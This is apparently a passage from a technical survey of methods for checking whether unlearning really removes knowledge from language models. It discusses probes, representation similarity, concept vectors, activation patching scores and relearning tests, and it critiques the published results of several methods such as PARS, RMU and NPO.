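$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{\ell \in P}\min_{\phi_\ell}\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}(\theta,\phi_\ell),$$

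where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is ordinary training on the retain set, and $\phi_\ell$ is the probe at layer $\ell$. The inner minimum finds the probe that best predicts the forget-set text. Because of the minus sign, the model's weights then move to increase that probe's loss. The experiments used four layers at a time. Compared with NPO, this added about two hours of training on each benchmark and needed 15 to 50 percent more memory.

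The paper's introduction describes large improvements, including "perfect" forgetting on TOFU, but its results tables show smaller ones. In the selected results below, lower numbers are better. SAM is a variant of NPO designed to resist retraining.

| Test | Original | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, answers that imply the true one | 26.7 | 18.6 | – | 13.0 |
| TOFU, a leak in 64 samples | 84.3 | 75.9 | – | 73.7 |
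| TOFU, true answers after relearning | – | 20.4 | – | 20.4 |
| MUSE news, verbatim score after relearning | – | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| MUSE news, knowledge score after relearning | – | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |

The score of 13.0 is the best in the TOFU comparison, but it isn't perfect forgetting. The introduction reports an 82.7 percent reduction in leaks over 64 samples, but the table shows a drop from 84.3 to 73.7, which is about 13 percent. For relearning on MUSE, the introduction reports improvements over SAM of 61 percent for verbatim text and 19 percent for knowledge, but the table's figures give 35 and 10 percent. On TOFU, PARS resisted relearning no better than NPO.

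One result suggests that PARS makes the forgotten text too improbable. Reisizadeh and colleagues use Min-K%++ to measure how improbable the model finds the least likely tokens of a text, compared with the range of probabilities it gives to other possible tokens. On TOFU's forget set, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. They treat the lowest score as the best, but text that a model had never seen should not be over a hundred standard deviations less likely than the average token, so the score could reveal which authors were removed.

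The training objective need not lead to this. A probe that assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has a loss of $\log V$, so the best probe's loss cannot exceed $\log V$. In practice, the model changes during training, and while the probe is out of date, the loss can rise above $\log V$, as in gradient ascent. Training against one kind of probe can also leave information that another kind would find. A fair test of PARS would therefore use probes of a different design, at layers that PARS did not train on, with a retain-only model for comparison.

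### The disagreement over RMU

RMU does best in the linear audit, with 0.08 bits of residual knowledge, and Li and colleagues had already found little hazardous knowledge in its layers with linear probes. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) also rates it as robust, using answers, logits and probes. Reisizadeh and colleagues got the opposite result with generative probes, which write free answers from the hidden states. RMU was considerably more vulnerable to these probes than SimNPO or NPO, even though it had the lowest accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, at 31.2 percent against 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO.

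Generative probes are linear too, although Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that they can extract what linear probes fail to detect. A generative probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and applies softmax, just as a linear probe with many categories would. The two kinds of probe differ in what they predict and what they are trained on. Li and colleagues' probes chose among only four options, and those of Goel and colleagues predicted only membership in the forget set. The generative probes were trained on whole answers from the forget set, with a training signal at every token.

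How RMU works probably also matters. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) compared Zephyr-7B, the model that Li and colleagues had used, with its RMU version. On hazardous prompts, the RMU version's hidden states suddenly became much longer at layer 8, where the method had trained them towards a random vector. The researchers estimated the direction of this added vector separately for biology and cybersecurity, then blocked the model from writing to either direction. The model's answers became coherent again, and it regained about 71 percent of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and 45 percent on the cybersecurity ones.

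Most of the biology knowledge was therefore still in the model, under a large vector that had nothing to do with it. If RMU added exactly the same vector $c\,u$ to every hidden state, it would hide nothing from a linear probe, because

$$w \cdot (h + c\,u) + b = w \cdot h + (b + c\,w \cdot u),$$

and training the probe would simply choose a different constant. But the model rescales its hidden states to a standard size before later layers process them. Suppose two states have length 10 and differ by 4. If RMU adds a vector of length 200 to both and the next step shrinks them back to a length of about 10, they now differ by only 0.2. A probe needs weights about 20 times larger to detect the same difference, and a probe with a penalty on large weights or a short training run could easily miss it. Fifty passes over complete answers give the generative probe a better chance. This explanation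 fits the evidence, but nobody in these studies ran both kinds of probe on the same states with the same training questions.

The added vector cannot explain all the lost accuracy, because blocking it did not fully restore that accuracy. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that RMU also redirected neurons that the model had used for hazardous topics, although their preliminary tests were inconclusive. If RMU had fully reached its target, the model would have to give the same answer about every forgotten person, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes, and no probe at that layer could tell these people apart.

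The choice of layer can also make a probe's result misleading. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, so the hidden states below them are identical to the original model's, and a probe there will find as much as it did before unlearning. This shows that the early layers still contain the information, but not whether the edited model can use it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw a similar effect in an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the classifier give a label chosen by an attacker. After they edited one layer, the attack mostly failed, but probes could still detect the pattern in earlier layers.

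RMU's low score in the audit by Goel and colleagues is harder to explain. If RMU moves only the forget-set states to a distant point, as designed, a simple probe should separate them from the other states almost perfectly. In the audit, a probe on the original model's states also identified forget-set texts fairly well, so the two probes should have agreed, and RMU should have had a high residual-knowledge score rather than the lowest. It is therefore doubtful that the score measures how much knowledge RMU erased.

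### Comparing hidden states with those of retrained models

Another approach compares hidden states directly and needs no probe. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten image classifiers without one category of CIFAR-10, and asked whether unlearned classifiers had hidden states like theirs. Individual numbers in a hidden state are not comparable between models, because two networks can learn the same features in a different order or orientation. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing how the models relate images to one another. If each row of $X$ is one model's hidden state for an image, and $Y$ has the other model's states for the same images, both with their averages subtracted, then

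$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}.$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the similarity between the first model's representations of every pair of images, and the formula measures how closely this matrix matches the second model's. A value of 1 means the two matrices are the same up to scale.

The table below shows some of the results. The first two columns give the percentages of the forgotten images that the classifier and a linear probe, respectively, labeled correctly. The last column gives the average CKA with the ten retrained models on those images.

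| Model | Classifier | Linear probe | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 0.580 |
| Another retrained model | 0 | 45.1 | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 46.0 | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0 | 70.2 | 0.603 |
| POUR-P | 0 | 83.4 | 0.627 |
| Amnesiac | 0 | 74.7 | 0.087 |

CKA between pairs of retrained models ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. All seven unlearning methods that Yong and colleagues tested scored below this range, although most had reduced the classifier's accuracy on the forgotten category to zero. The retrained model they held out as a check scored within the range. They treat a value outside the range as evidence of a difference from retraining, but they don't treat a value inside it as proof of forgetting.

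Hidden states can differ from a retrained model's without containing residual knowledge. SCRUB's probe accuracy is almost the same as a retrained model's, but its CKA is lower than the original model's, even though the original had forgotten nothing. POUR-P has a higher CKA than the other methods in the table, but a probe recovers the forgotten category from it most often. Amnesiac's CKA is so low that the method must have thoroughly rearranged the hidden states, which could be damage as easily as incomplete forgetting. Changes in the hidden states on the retained images, which should have stayed the same, also point to damage. Yong and colleagues measured the average shift in these states and compared its direction with the shift caused by retraining. The cosine between the two directions was 0.54 for the extra retrained model but −0.28 for SCRUB, so SCRUB had moved these states partly in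 the opposite direction.

Each experiment needs its own retrained models as a baseline, because their probe accuracy can vary widely between experiments. It was 45 percent here and 77 percent in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Gao and colleagues, even though both experiments removed one category from the same dataset.

For small image classifiers this takes little compute, and all ten took less than one GPU-hour in total. Yong and colleagues did not test language models, but they suggest that when the data to be deleted come from fine-tuning, researchers could repeat only that stage, which is how TOFU's retain-only models are made. Researchers could fine-tune several such models with different random seeds and train the generative probes on each.

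## Intervening on weights and activations

A probe may read an author's genre from a hidden state even if the model never uses that information to answer. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe is a separate model, so its accuracy shows a correlation between the hidden state and the genre, not whether the genre affects the original model's predictions. To test for that effect, researchers change the model's weights or activations and observe how its output changes.

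*Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses removal. Suppose a linear probe for the genre has a weight vector $w$ of length 1. Replacing the hidden state $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

sets the component along $w$ to zero. Other directions may also carry the genre, so the researchers train a new probe on the changed states, remove its direction too, and repeat. The model then finishes its computation from the edited state. If its answers get worse, it was probably using something in the removed directions. Deleting directions can also do general damage, so a control removes the same number of random directions, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) explains. Belinkov describes interventions with both outcomes: one found that probes can identify features that the model uses, another that they do not always do so.

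Removing information from a model's hidden states is less useful after unlearning. If the model no longer gives Carmen Montenegro's genre, deleting the genre from its hidden states would not visibly change its answers. Researchers therefore either examine the weights that store the knowledge or use activation patching, which copies hidden states into a model that can still express what they contain. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removal tests whether taking information away affects a model's behavior, while patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce that behavior.

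### Vectors that store a concept

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The output of the MLP is a weighted sum,

$$o = \sum_j m_j\,v_j.$$

The vectors $v_j$, called value vectors, are part of the model's weights and are the same for every text, while the coefficients $m_j$ depend on the text. Many researchers think of the MLP as a memory in which the value vectors are the stored contents and the coefficients determine how strongly the model retrieves each one.

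Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examined whether unlearning changes these contents. The details here come from the paper's 2024 version, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They interpret a value vector by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, as if it were a final hidden state, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For one vector in layer 20 of Llama 2 7B, the highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row" and "wand". They call a vector with such a clear theme a concept vector, and their collection of them ConceptVectors.

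Llama 2 7B has 352,256 value vectors, too many to inspect by hand. Hong, Yu and colleagues first used the average token score to discard 30 percent of them. This step probably does little to find concepts, because a higher average raises all logits equally and softmax cancels the increase. GPT-4 then rated how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector expressed a concept, and the researchers chose from the highest-rated vectors by hand.

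They checked each choice by adding random noise to the vector, then asking the model ten questions about the vector's concept and others about five different concepts. They kept the vector only if the answers about its own concept changed substantially and the other answers stayed similar. This left 105 of 130 vectors in Llama 2 and 180 of 245 in OLMo-7B.

The table shows how several unlearning methods changed Llama 2. The first column is the overlap between a vector's top tokens before and after unlearning (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one), and the second is the cosine similarity between the two versions of the vector. The last two columns give the word overlap (BLEU) between the model's answers before and after unlearning. MEMIT edits facts in the MLP weights, here by replacing the true answer with a meaningless one. "Needle" adds noise to the concept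 vector and then runs gradient ascent on that vector alone.

| Method | Top tokens | Cosine | Answers about the concept | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT | 0.725 | 0.924 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.179 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

An overlap of 0.988 between two sets of 200 tokens means that only about one token changed. The three fine-tuning methods changed the model's answers drastically but left the concept vectors almost unchanged. Restricting NPO to the matrices that contain the value vectors made no real difference. In OLMo, the overlap stayed at 0.959 or higher after every fine-tuning method.

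Unlearning did reduce how strongly the model retrieved the vectors. Across questions about ten concepts, the average coefficient of the concept vector fell from 2.50 in the original Llama model to 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Two jailbreak prompts raised it to about 3.1 in the gradient difference model and 2.1 in the DPO model. Hong, Yu and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses the stored knowledge and that jailbreaks can undo this. But the same prompts also raised the coefficient in the original model, by 0.8 and 1.1, so their effect is not specific to unlearning. A prompt in a language with little training data lowered the coefficient in all three models.

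The noise test is weaker evidence that the vectors contain the knowledge. A value vector in Llama 2 has 4,096 entries, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a length of about 6.4. The cosine of 0.179 implies that the original vectors had a length of only a little over 1. The damaged vector is mostly noise, and the model adds it to its hidden state whenever the topic comes up. That could spoil an answer even if the original vector had contributed nothing to it. Damaging a randomly chosen concept vector barely affected the answers. This rules out general damage, but the effect may have been small only because the model hardly uses that vector on these questions. Setting the concept vector to zero would be a cleaner test.

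Needle was also less selective than the paper's abstract suggests. Its answers about the target concept were only slightly further from the originals than those about other concepts (0.462 against 0.534). It was much more selective in a separate experiment with ten concepts and jailbreak prompts, where it could hold the overlap at or below 0.05 for the target while keeping it between 0.7 and 0.8 for other concepts.

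A vector that promotes "Harry", "wand" and "Hog" evidently relates to Harry Potter, but those tokens don't show that it stores who created him or who his friends are. Hong, Yu and colleagues also selected concepts that have a clear vector, and they acknowledge that attention layers and other vectors may store facts about the same concept. The near-perfect cosines are good evidence that fine-tuning left these traces in place, but they don't measure everything the model knows about a concept. A fictitious author whom a model learned about only from TOFU's 20 questions may have no such vector.

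### Restoring parts of the original model

If the stored vectors hardly change, something else must account for the new answers. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for it by putting parts of the original model back into the unlearned one. They used the same two models and unlearned ten well-known concepts in each, with DPO or gradient difference. In separate experiments, they restored the value vectors, the MLP coefficients or the attention outputs, five neighboring layers at a time.

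They measured success with a knowledge recovery score,

$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{error after restoration}}{\text{error before restoration}},$$

where the error is the mean squared difference between the model's logits and those of the original model over the next 30 tokens. A score of 1 means that the original logits have returned.

Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring attention outputs raised the score above 0.3 in one set of layers and above 0.4 in another. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more. Restoring attention outputs and coefficients together gave peaks above 0.9. Hong, Zou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the stored knowledge intact and changes how the model retrieves it.

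The result for the value vectors is convincing as far as it goes: the changes to those weights are too small to explain the lost answers. The recoveries are harder to interpret, because the restored coefficients and attention outputs are not weights. They come from running the original model on the same question, so they may already contain the answer. Feeding them into the last layers shows that those layers can still turn the original model's signals into the right words. It does not show that the unlearned model could ever produce those signals itself. (The error also uses raw logits, so it counts a shift in their overall level that would not affect any answer.)

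### Changes in sensitivity

ConceptVectors depends on finding a suitable vector first. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, published in September, use a measure that covers the attention and MLP matrices of the whole model. For each weight $\theta_i$ and a collection of texts $C$, they compute

$$\hat F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

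where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the ordinary training loss on text $x$. A large value means that a small change in the weight would strongly affect the loss on these texts. The measure, CoFi (short for Concept Fisher), is the percentage by which the full list of these values changes during unlearning.

They applied it to the forget set, to "adjacent" text from the same field whose content the model should still know, and to general text. A well-targeted method should change the forget-set sensitivities more than the adjacent ones. For comparison, they also measured the relative loss of accuracy on WMDP questions and on related MMLU subjects, such as virology and computer security. These are some of the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in percent.

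| Method | CoFi, forget | CoFi, adjacent | Accuracy loss, forget | Accuracy loss, adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1 | 6.0 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.4 | 6.6 | 53.9 | 49.2 |
| NPO | 6.1 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 16.4 |
| SimNPO | 6.6 | 11.6 | 32.0 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 7.6 | 17.8 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2 | 6.9 | 55.1 | 57.4 |

The two measures disagree most clearly on NPO, SimNPO and DPO. These methods reduced accuracy more on the hazardous topics than on the adjacent ones, but by CoFi they changed the adjacent topics about twice as much as the hazardous ones. For DPO, sensitivity on adjacent text changed by 17.8 percent, while accuracy fell by only 6.6 percent. Across all 12 methods, the correlation between the CoFi gap (forget minus adjacent) and the accuracy gap was −0.13. Twelve methods are too few to establish that the two gaps are unrelated, since the data are consistent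 with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.48.

Ataee and Triantafillou leave open which measure is right when CoFi and the question results disagree. CoFi may detect damage that the questions missed, or internal changes that have no effect on behavior. Some of CoFi's distinctions are also fragile. It places RMU and Adaptive-RMU in different classes because RMU changed the forget set slightly more than the adjacent text and Adaptive-RMU changed it slightly less, but the 95 percent error ranges overlap in both cases. RMU also falls into a different class on Zephyr-7B, and on Qwen3-32B CoFi detects barely any change from RMU.

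CoFi also depends on the model's output, even though it assigns a value to each weight, because the gradient of the loss depends on the probabilities the model gives to the text. An unlearning method that only suppressed those probabilities would change the gradients and sensitivities throughout the network. On TOFU, most runs gave changes close to zero. Removing a few fictitious authors may need only a small adjustment, so a value near zero could occur there whether unlearning succeeded or failed.

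Ataee and Triantafillou caution that CoFi does not measure whether knowledge is gone. When they retrained the eight models whose general abilities had survived, those that had changed more on the forget set tended to recover more of the forgotten accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76.

### Patching hidden states into the original model

Activation patching offers a more direct test of what an unlearned model still computes. The researcher copies a hidden state from one run into another and lets the second run continue from there. Both runs can use the same model with different texts, or different models with the same text. (A 2025 audit, *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, instead perturbs an unlearned model's own activations to see whether forgotten answers reappear.)

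In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) copy hidden states from the unlearned model into the original model, the reverse of the restoration experiments. They test whether the original model, which can express the forgotten fact, still does so with the unlearned model's states. Their Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) runs from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for knowledge erased as thoroughly as in a retain-only model.

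They first split each answer into an opening and the phrase that contains the fact. In one example, the opening ends with "predominantly writes in the genre of" and the phrase is "Historical Fiction". The models read the whole true answer in a single pass, but the score uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the phrase. This solves the problem, described in the first section, that most of an answer repeats the question. Let $s$ be the average log-probability that the unmodified original model gives to the tokens in the phrase.

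In the first stage, a retain-only model reads the same text. The researchers take its hidden states at layer $l$, at the positions from which the model predicts the phrase, and put them into the original model in place of its own. The layers above then finish the computation. If the average log-probability is now $s_l^{\text{ret}}$, the baseline drop is

$$b_l = s - s_l^{\text{ret}}.$$

A large drop means that the original model's states at this layer contain some information about the fact and the retain-only model's states lack that information. The set $K$ contains the layers where the drop is greater than 0.05, which is a fall of about 5 percent in the typical token probability.

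The second stage repeats this with hidden states from the unlearned model, which gives the drop $u_l = s - s_l^{\text{unl}}$. The erasure ratio of a layer is $u_l/b_l$, with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. If the unlearned model's states harm the prediction as much as the retain-only model's do, the ratio is 1. If they do no harm, it is 0. The score for the question is the average of these ratios, weighted by the baseline drops:

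$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_{l \in K} b_l\,\min\left(1, \max\left(0, u_l/b_l\right)\right)}{\sum_{l \in K} b_l}.$$

Suppose only two layers pass the threshold.

| Layer | Baseline drop | Unlearned drop | Erasure ratio | Drop × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 3.0 | | | 1.5 |

The score is $1.5/3.0 = 0.5$. A plain average of the ratios would be 0.625, but the first layer counts twice as much because its baseline drop is twice as large. If the unlearned drop in the second layer were 3.0 instead of 1.0, the score would stay the same because each ratio is capped at 1. Lee, Kim and Jo acknowledge that this cap hides unlearning that goes too far.

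The model's score is the average over all questions. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU, about 11 of the 16 layers pass the threshold for a typical question. Six of the 400 questions have no such layer and are excluded.

The score gives more weight to layers near the output. In one example, the baseline drop rises from 0.05 at layer 7 to 0.35, 0.84, 1.30 and 1.71 at layers 9, 11, 13 and 15 (the final layer). If these were the only layers, an edit that removed the fact from only the final hidden state would score 0.40. An edit to the output matrix alone would score 0, because the original model uses its own output matrix. The score therefore depends on where a method suppresses a fact as well as on whether it erases it.

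### A check on models with known training data

Lee, Kim and Jo tested the score on models that had seen different shares of the forget set. They measured all of TOFU's retain-only models against the 10 percent forget set. These models were trained without 1, 5 or 10 percent of TOFU's fictitious authors, so they had never seen 10, 50 or 100 percent of that set.

| Share of the forget set never seen | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
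|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results in the first and last rows were guaranteed, because copying a model's states into itself changes nothing and the model in the last row also supplied the baseline. The two middle rows are informative. They are close to the 0.10 and 0.50 expected if every unseen fact scored 1 and every seen fact scored 0, which is good evidence that the score responds to missing facts and not just to any difference in training. The score ranked first in its developers' comparison of 20 measures, which a later section examines.

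Unlike the full score, a simpler version does not need a retain-only model. It averages the drops from the second stage alone, over all layers and questions, and it ranked 150 unlearned models almost identically to the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994. Researchers can therefore use it on benchmarks like WMDP, where they cannot train a retain-only model, although the average has no fixed value that corresponds to complete erasure. The close match between the rankings also means that a model's rank depends almost entirely on how much its hidden states disturb the original model's predictions, whatever the cause.

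### Differences between methods and questions

Lee, Kim and Jo compared UDS with the logit lens, which applies the original model's output matrix directly to each layer's hidden states. In one case, the phrase to predict was "historical fiction" and the unlearning method was the refusal-based IdkDPO. The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, with ratios of 1 in the middle layers. UDS was only 0.21, and no layer had a ratio above about 0.25. The two methods necessarily agreed at the last layer, where only the output step remains.

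Their explanation is that unlearning had moved the hidden states to positions where the output matrix could not decode them, while the original model's remaining layers could still process them. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the plain logit lens in its audit for the same reason.

However, part of the recovered answer could come from the original model, which receives the hidden states. The experiment replaces states only at the positions that predict the phrase. The original model keeps its own states everywhere else, including at the author's name, and attention in later layers can still draw on them. The baseline partly corrects for this, because the original model also contributes when it receives states from the retain-only model. But the correction assumes that both sets of states interfere equally with that contribution. A state from the retain-only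 model may strongly favor a wrong genre, while a state from the unlearned model may favor none, which lets the original model retrieve the answer itself. The unlearned model's state would then appear to contain knowledge that it lacks.

To compare methods, Lee, Kim and Jo chose the best configuration of each by its scores for memorization, privacy and general usefulness. The UDS was 0.82 for AltPO, 0.74 for SimNPO, 0.69 for IdkDPO, 0.67 for RMU, 0.62 for NPO, 0.52 for GradDiff and 0.25 for IdkNLL. A method's score depends on the configuration chosen. When they also used UDS to choose, they picked an NPO model with a higher learning rate, and its UDS was 0.20 higher.

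AltPO's high score is hard to interpret because the method trains the model on a plausible false answer. If a hidden state carried both the true answer, "historical fiction", and a stronger false one, "romance", the original model would give the true answer a low probability, and the score would rise. UDS tracks only the probability of the true answer, so it cannot distinguish a fact that has been removed from one that is outweighed by a falsehood. A version that also ranked the true answer against several wrong ones would better match the definition of knowledge used earlier.

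The score also varied by question type. The table shows one model unlearned with IdkNLL, which trains it to answer "I don't know".

| Type of answer | Questions | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |
| All | 361 | 0.076 |

Except on yes-or-no questions, training on refusals barely changed the model's knowledge, as expected from its loss function. Membership inference could not reveal such differences, because its scores were close to zero for every IdkNLL configuration, while UDS ranged from 0.04 to 0.25.

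Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of a yes-or-no answer and therefore changes deeper layers. A simpler explanation is that the difference may reflect where the fact appears in the reply, not the kind of knowledge. For yes-or-no questions, the fact is in the first word of the reply, exactly where the model has learned to start its refusal. For the other types, the model usually reads an opening such as "The author's full name is" before it has to predict the fact, so it is already past the point where it would refuse. Measuring yes-or-no facts later in a sentence would distinguish between the two explanations.

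### Information in altered coordinates

The test assumes that the original model can read the unlearned model's hidden states. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the first is 3 for writers of historical fiction and −3 for everyone else. If unlearning rotates the coordinates by 90 degrees, the state $(3, 0)$ becomes $(0, 3)$. The unlearned model's later layers may have changed to read the second number, in which case they can still use the genre. But the original model's later layers read the first number, which is now 0, so the probability of the right answer falls and the test scores the genre as erased.

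One could, in principle, rotate all of a model's hidden states and adjust its weights to compensate, so that its answers stayed the same. The model would have lost no knowledge, but its UDS could be high.

Experiments with separately trained models show how large this effect can be. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) copied hidden states from an English model into models each of which had learned only French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese. The receiving model had to complete a sentence about one country's capital, and the copied state came from the name of another country. They counted how often the copied state raised the probability of the other country's capital.

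With states from the receiving model itself, this happened in 76 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the language. Random vectors gave about 50 percent. Unmodified states from the English model did worse than the random ones, although they carried the right country. Zhou and colleagues then rotated the English states before patching. They had found the rotation from translated sentence pairs, by choosing the matrix $W$ that minimizes

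$$\lVert XW - Y \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^\top W = I,$$

where the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' states for the same sentences. Success rose to between 66 and 85 percent. The information had been in the English states all along, in coordinates that the other models could not read.

Unlearning is a much milder change than training a new model from scratch, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights and trains only briefly. The IdkDPO case suggests that the original model's later layers can tolerate some displacement, but they may not tolerate all of it. The check on TOFU's retain-only models does not test this, because those models contain no forgotten facts encoded in new coordinates.

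The objection makes a high UDS less conclusive than a low one. If the original model predicts the fact much better from the unlearned model's states than from a retain-only model's states, the unlearned model's states probably still carry the fact, although the original model may contribute to the prediction. If the prediction is not much better, the fact may be gone, or the original model may be unable to use it in that form. To distinguish these cases, researchers could adapt the method of Zhou and colleagues by fitting a rotation between the unlearned and original models on texts from the retain set, applying it to the forget-set states, and measuring UDS again. A large fall in the score would mean that the first measurement had missed information.

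### RMU

This matters most for RMU, which adds a long vector to hidden states, because Arditi and Chughtai found that much of the biology knowledge was still present in those states. In a patched run, the same vector would enter the original model, whose normalization would shrink everything else in the state. The original model would then predict the fact badly, and UDS would count knowledge that is still present as erased.

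RMU nevertheless scored only 0.67, in the middle of the range, which may be because of the layers it changed. Lee, Kim and Jo tried versions whose three changed layers ended at layer 5, 10 or 15. The hidden states below the changed layers stay the same, so the erasure ratio there is exactly 0. With the five baseline drops listed earlier, a version that changed only layers 13 to 15 could score at most 0.71, however thoroughly it changed them, while a version that changed layers 3 to 5 could reach 1.

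Song and colleagues tested RMU models from both ends of the UDS scale. They retrained each model on some of the forgotten authors and counted how many answers about the others returned, beyond what the same training produced in a retain-only model. The excess was 70 percent for the models with a UDS of 0.17 and zero for those with a UDS of 0.99. So the high score did not come from a displacement that brief training could easily reverse. But the paper does not report how useful either group of models remained, and a model too damaged to answer any question would also show no recovery.

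The UDS for RMU can range from 0.17 to 0.99 depending on how a developer applies RMU, so these results give no reason to expect a single verdict on the method. They also do not resolve the conflicting probe results for RMU.

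## Retraining tests: does the knowledge return?

Activation patching can miss a fact that an unlearned model stores in altered coordinates, because the original model cannot read it there. Further training avoids this problem because the unlearned model's own layers can learn to use the information again. Suppose a model no longer names Carmen Montenegro's genre. A researcher trains it briefly on questions about other authors, and it then answers "historical fiction". If nothing in the new training text states or implies her genre, the model either still held the fact or guessed it.

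### The retain-only control

Guessing is a real possibility, because a few hundred questions about authors could teach any model which genres are common. A retain-only model given the same training shows how much this contributes. Let $A_u(n)$ be the unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten facts after $n$ steps of further training, and $A_r(n)$ the retain-only model's accuracy after the same steps. The evidence for residual knowledge is the difference

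$$A_u(n) - A_r(n).$$

Suppose, for example, that both models start at 30 percent, and training raises the unlearned model to 70 percent and the retain-only model to 45 percent. The training itself accounts for 15 points of the unlearned model's 40-point gain, and the other 25 suggest that the model still had some of the knowledge.

Comparison with a control can change the conclusion of a retraining test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made small image classifiers forget one handwritten digit, then refitted only the last layer on all ten digits. Accuracy on the forgotten digit rose from zero to 97.7 percent after one unlearning method and 96.8 percent after another. But classifiers retrained without the digit reached 95.3 percent on average after the same refitting, so nearly all of the apparent recovery would have happened without any leftover knowledge of the digit.

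An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than the control. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a digit produced it less often after brief relearning than a generator that had never seen it. They could not have known less about the digit than that generator did before training, so their slow relearning probably reflects resistance to training that the unlearning method left in the weights.

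Many papers retrain on the forget set itself, as Yang and colleagues did with the MUSE books, so their results also need this control. *BLADE* (2026) retrains on the forget set for one pass, and *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses the speed of relearning as a score. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with a retrained model on TOFU. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or refusals quickly regained the answers. The paper's own method slowed relearning, but not to the retrained model's rate.

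### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrain the model without teaching it the facts they test. They make a model unlearn a set of independent facts, split the set at random into a large part $T$ and a small part $V$, retrain the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. The facts are independent in that learning one, such as that Pac-Man came out in 1980, does not help a model work out another, such as that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. If training on the first fact restores the second, both must still have been stored in the model after unlearning.

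Their definition of erasure treats the fact itself as random. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0,$$

which means that the unlearned weights would not be predictably different if the answer had been different. This avoids the problem with mutual information described in the theory section, because here the fact varies instead of the question, and a model that never saw the fact has no information about it.

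Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and four collections: events of the twentieth century and their years, school and university subjects from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and randomly generated birth years for invented names. $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. They report a recovery rate,

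$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

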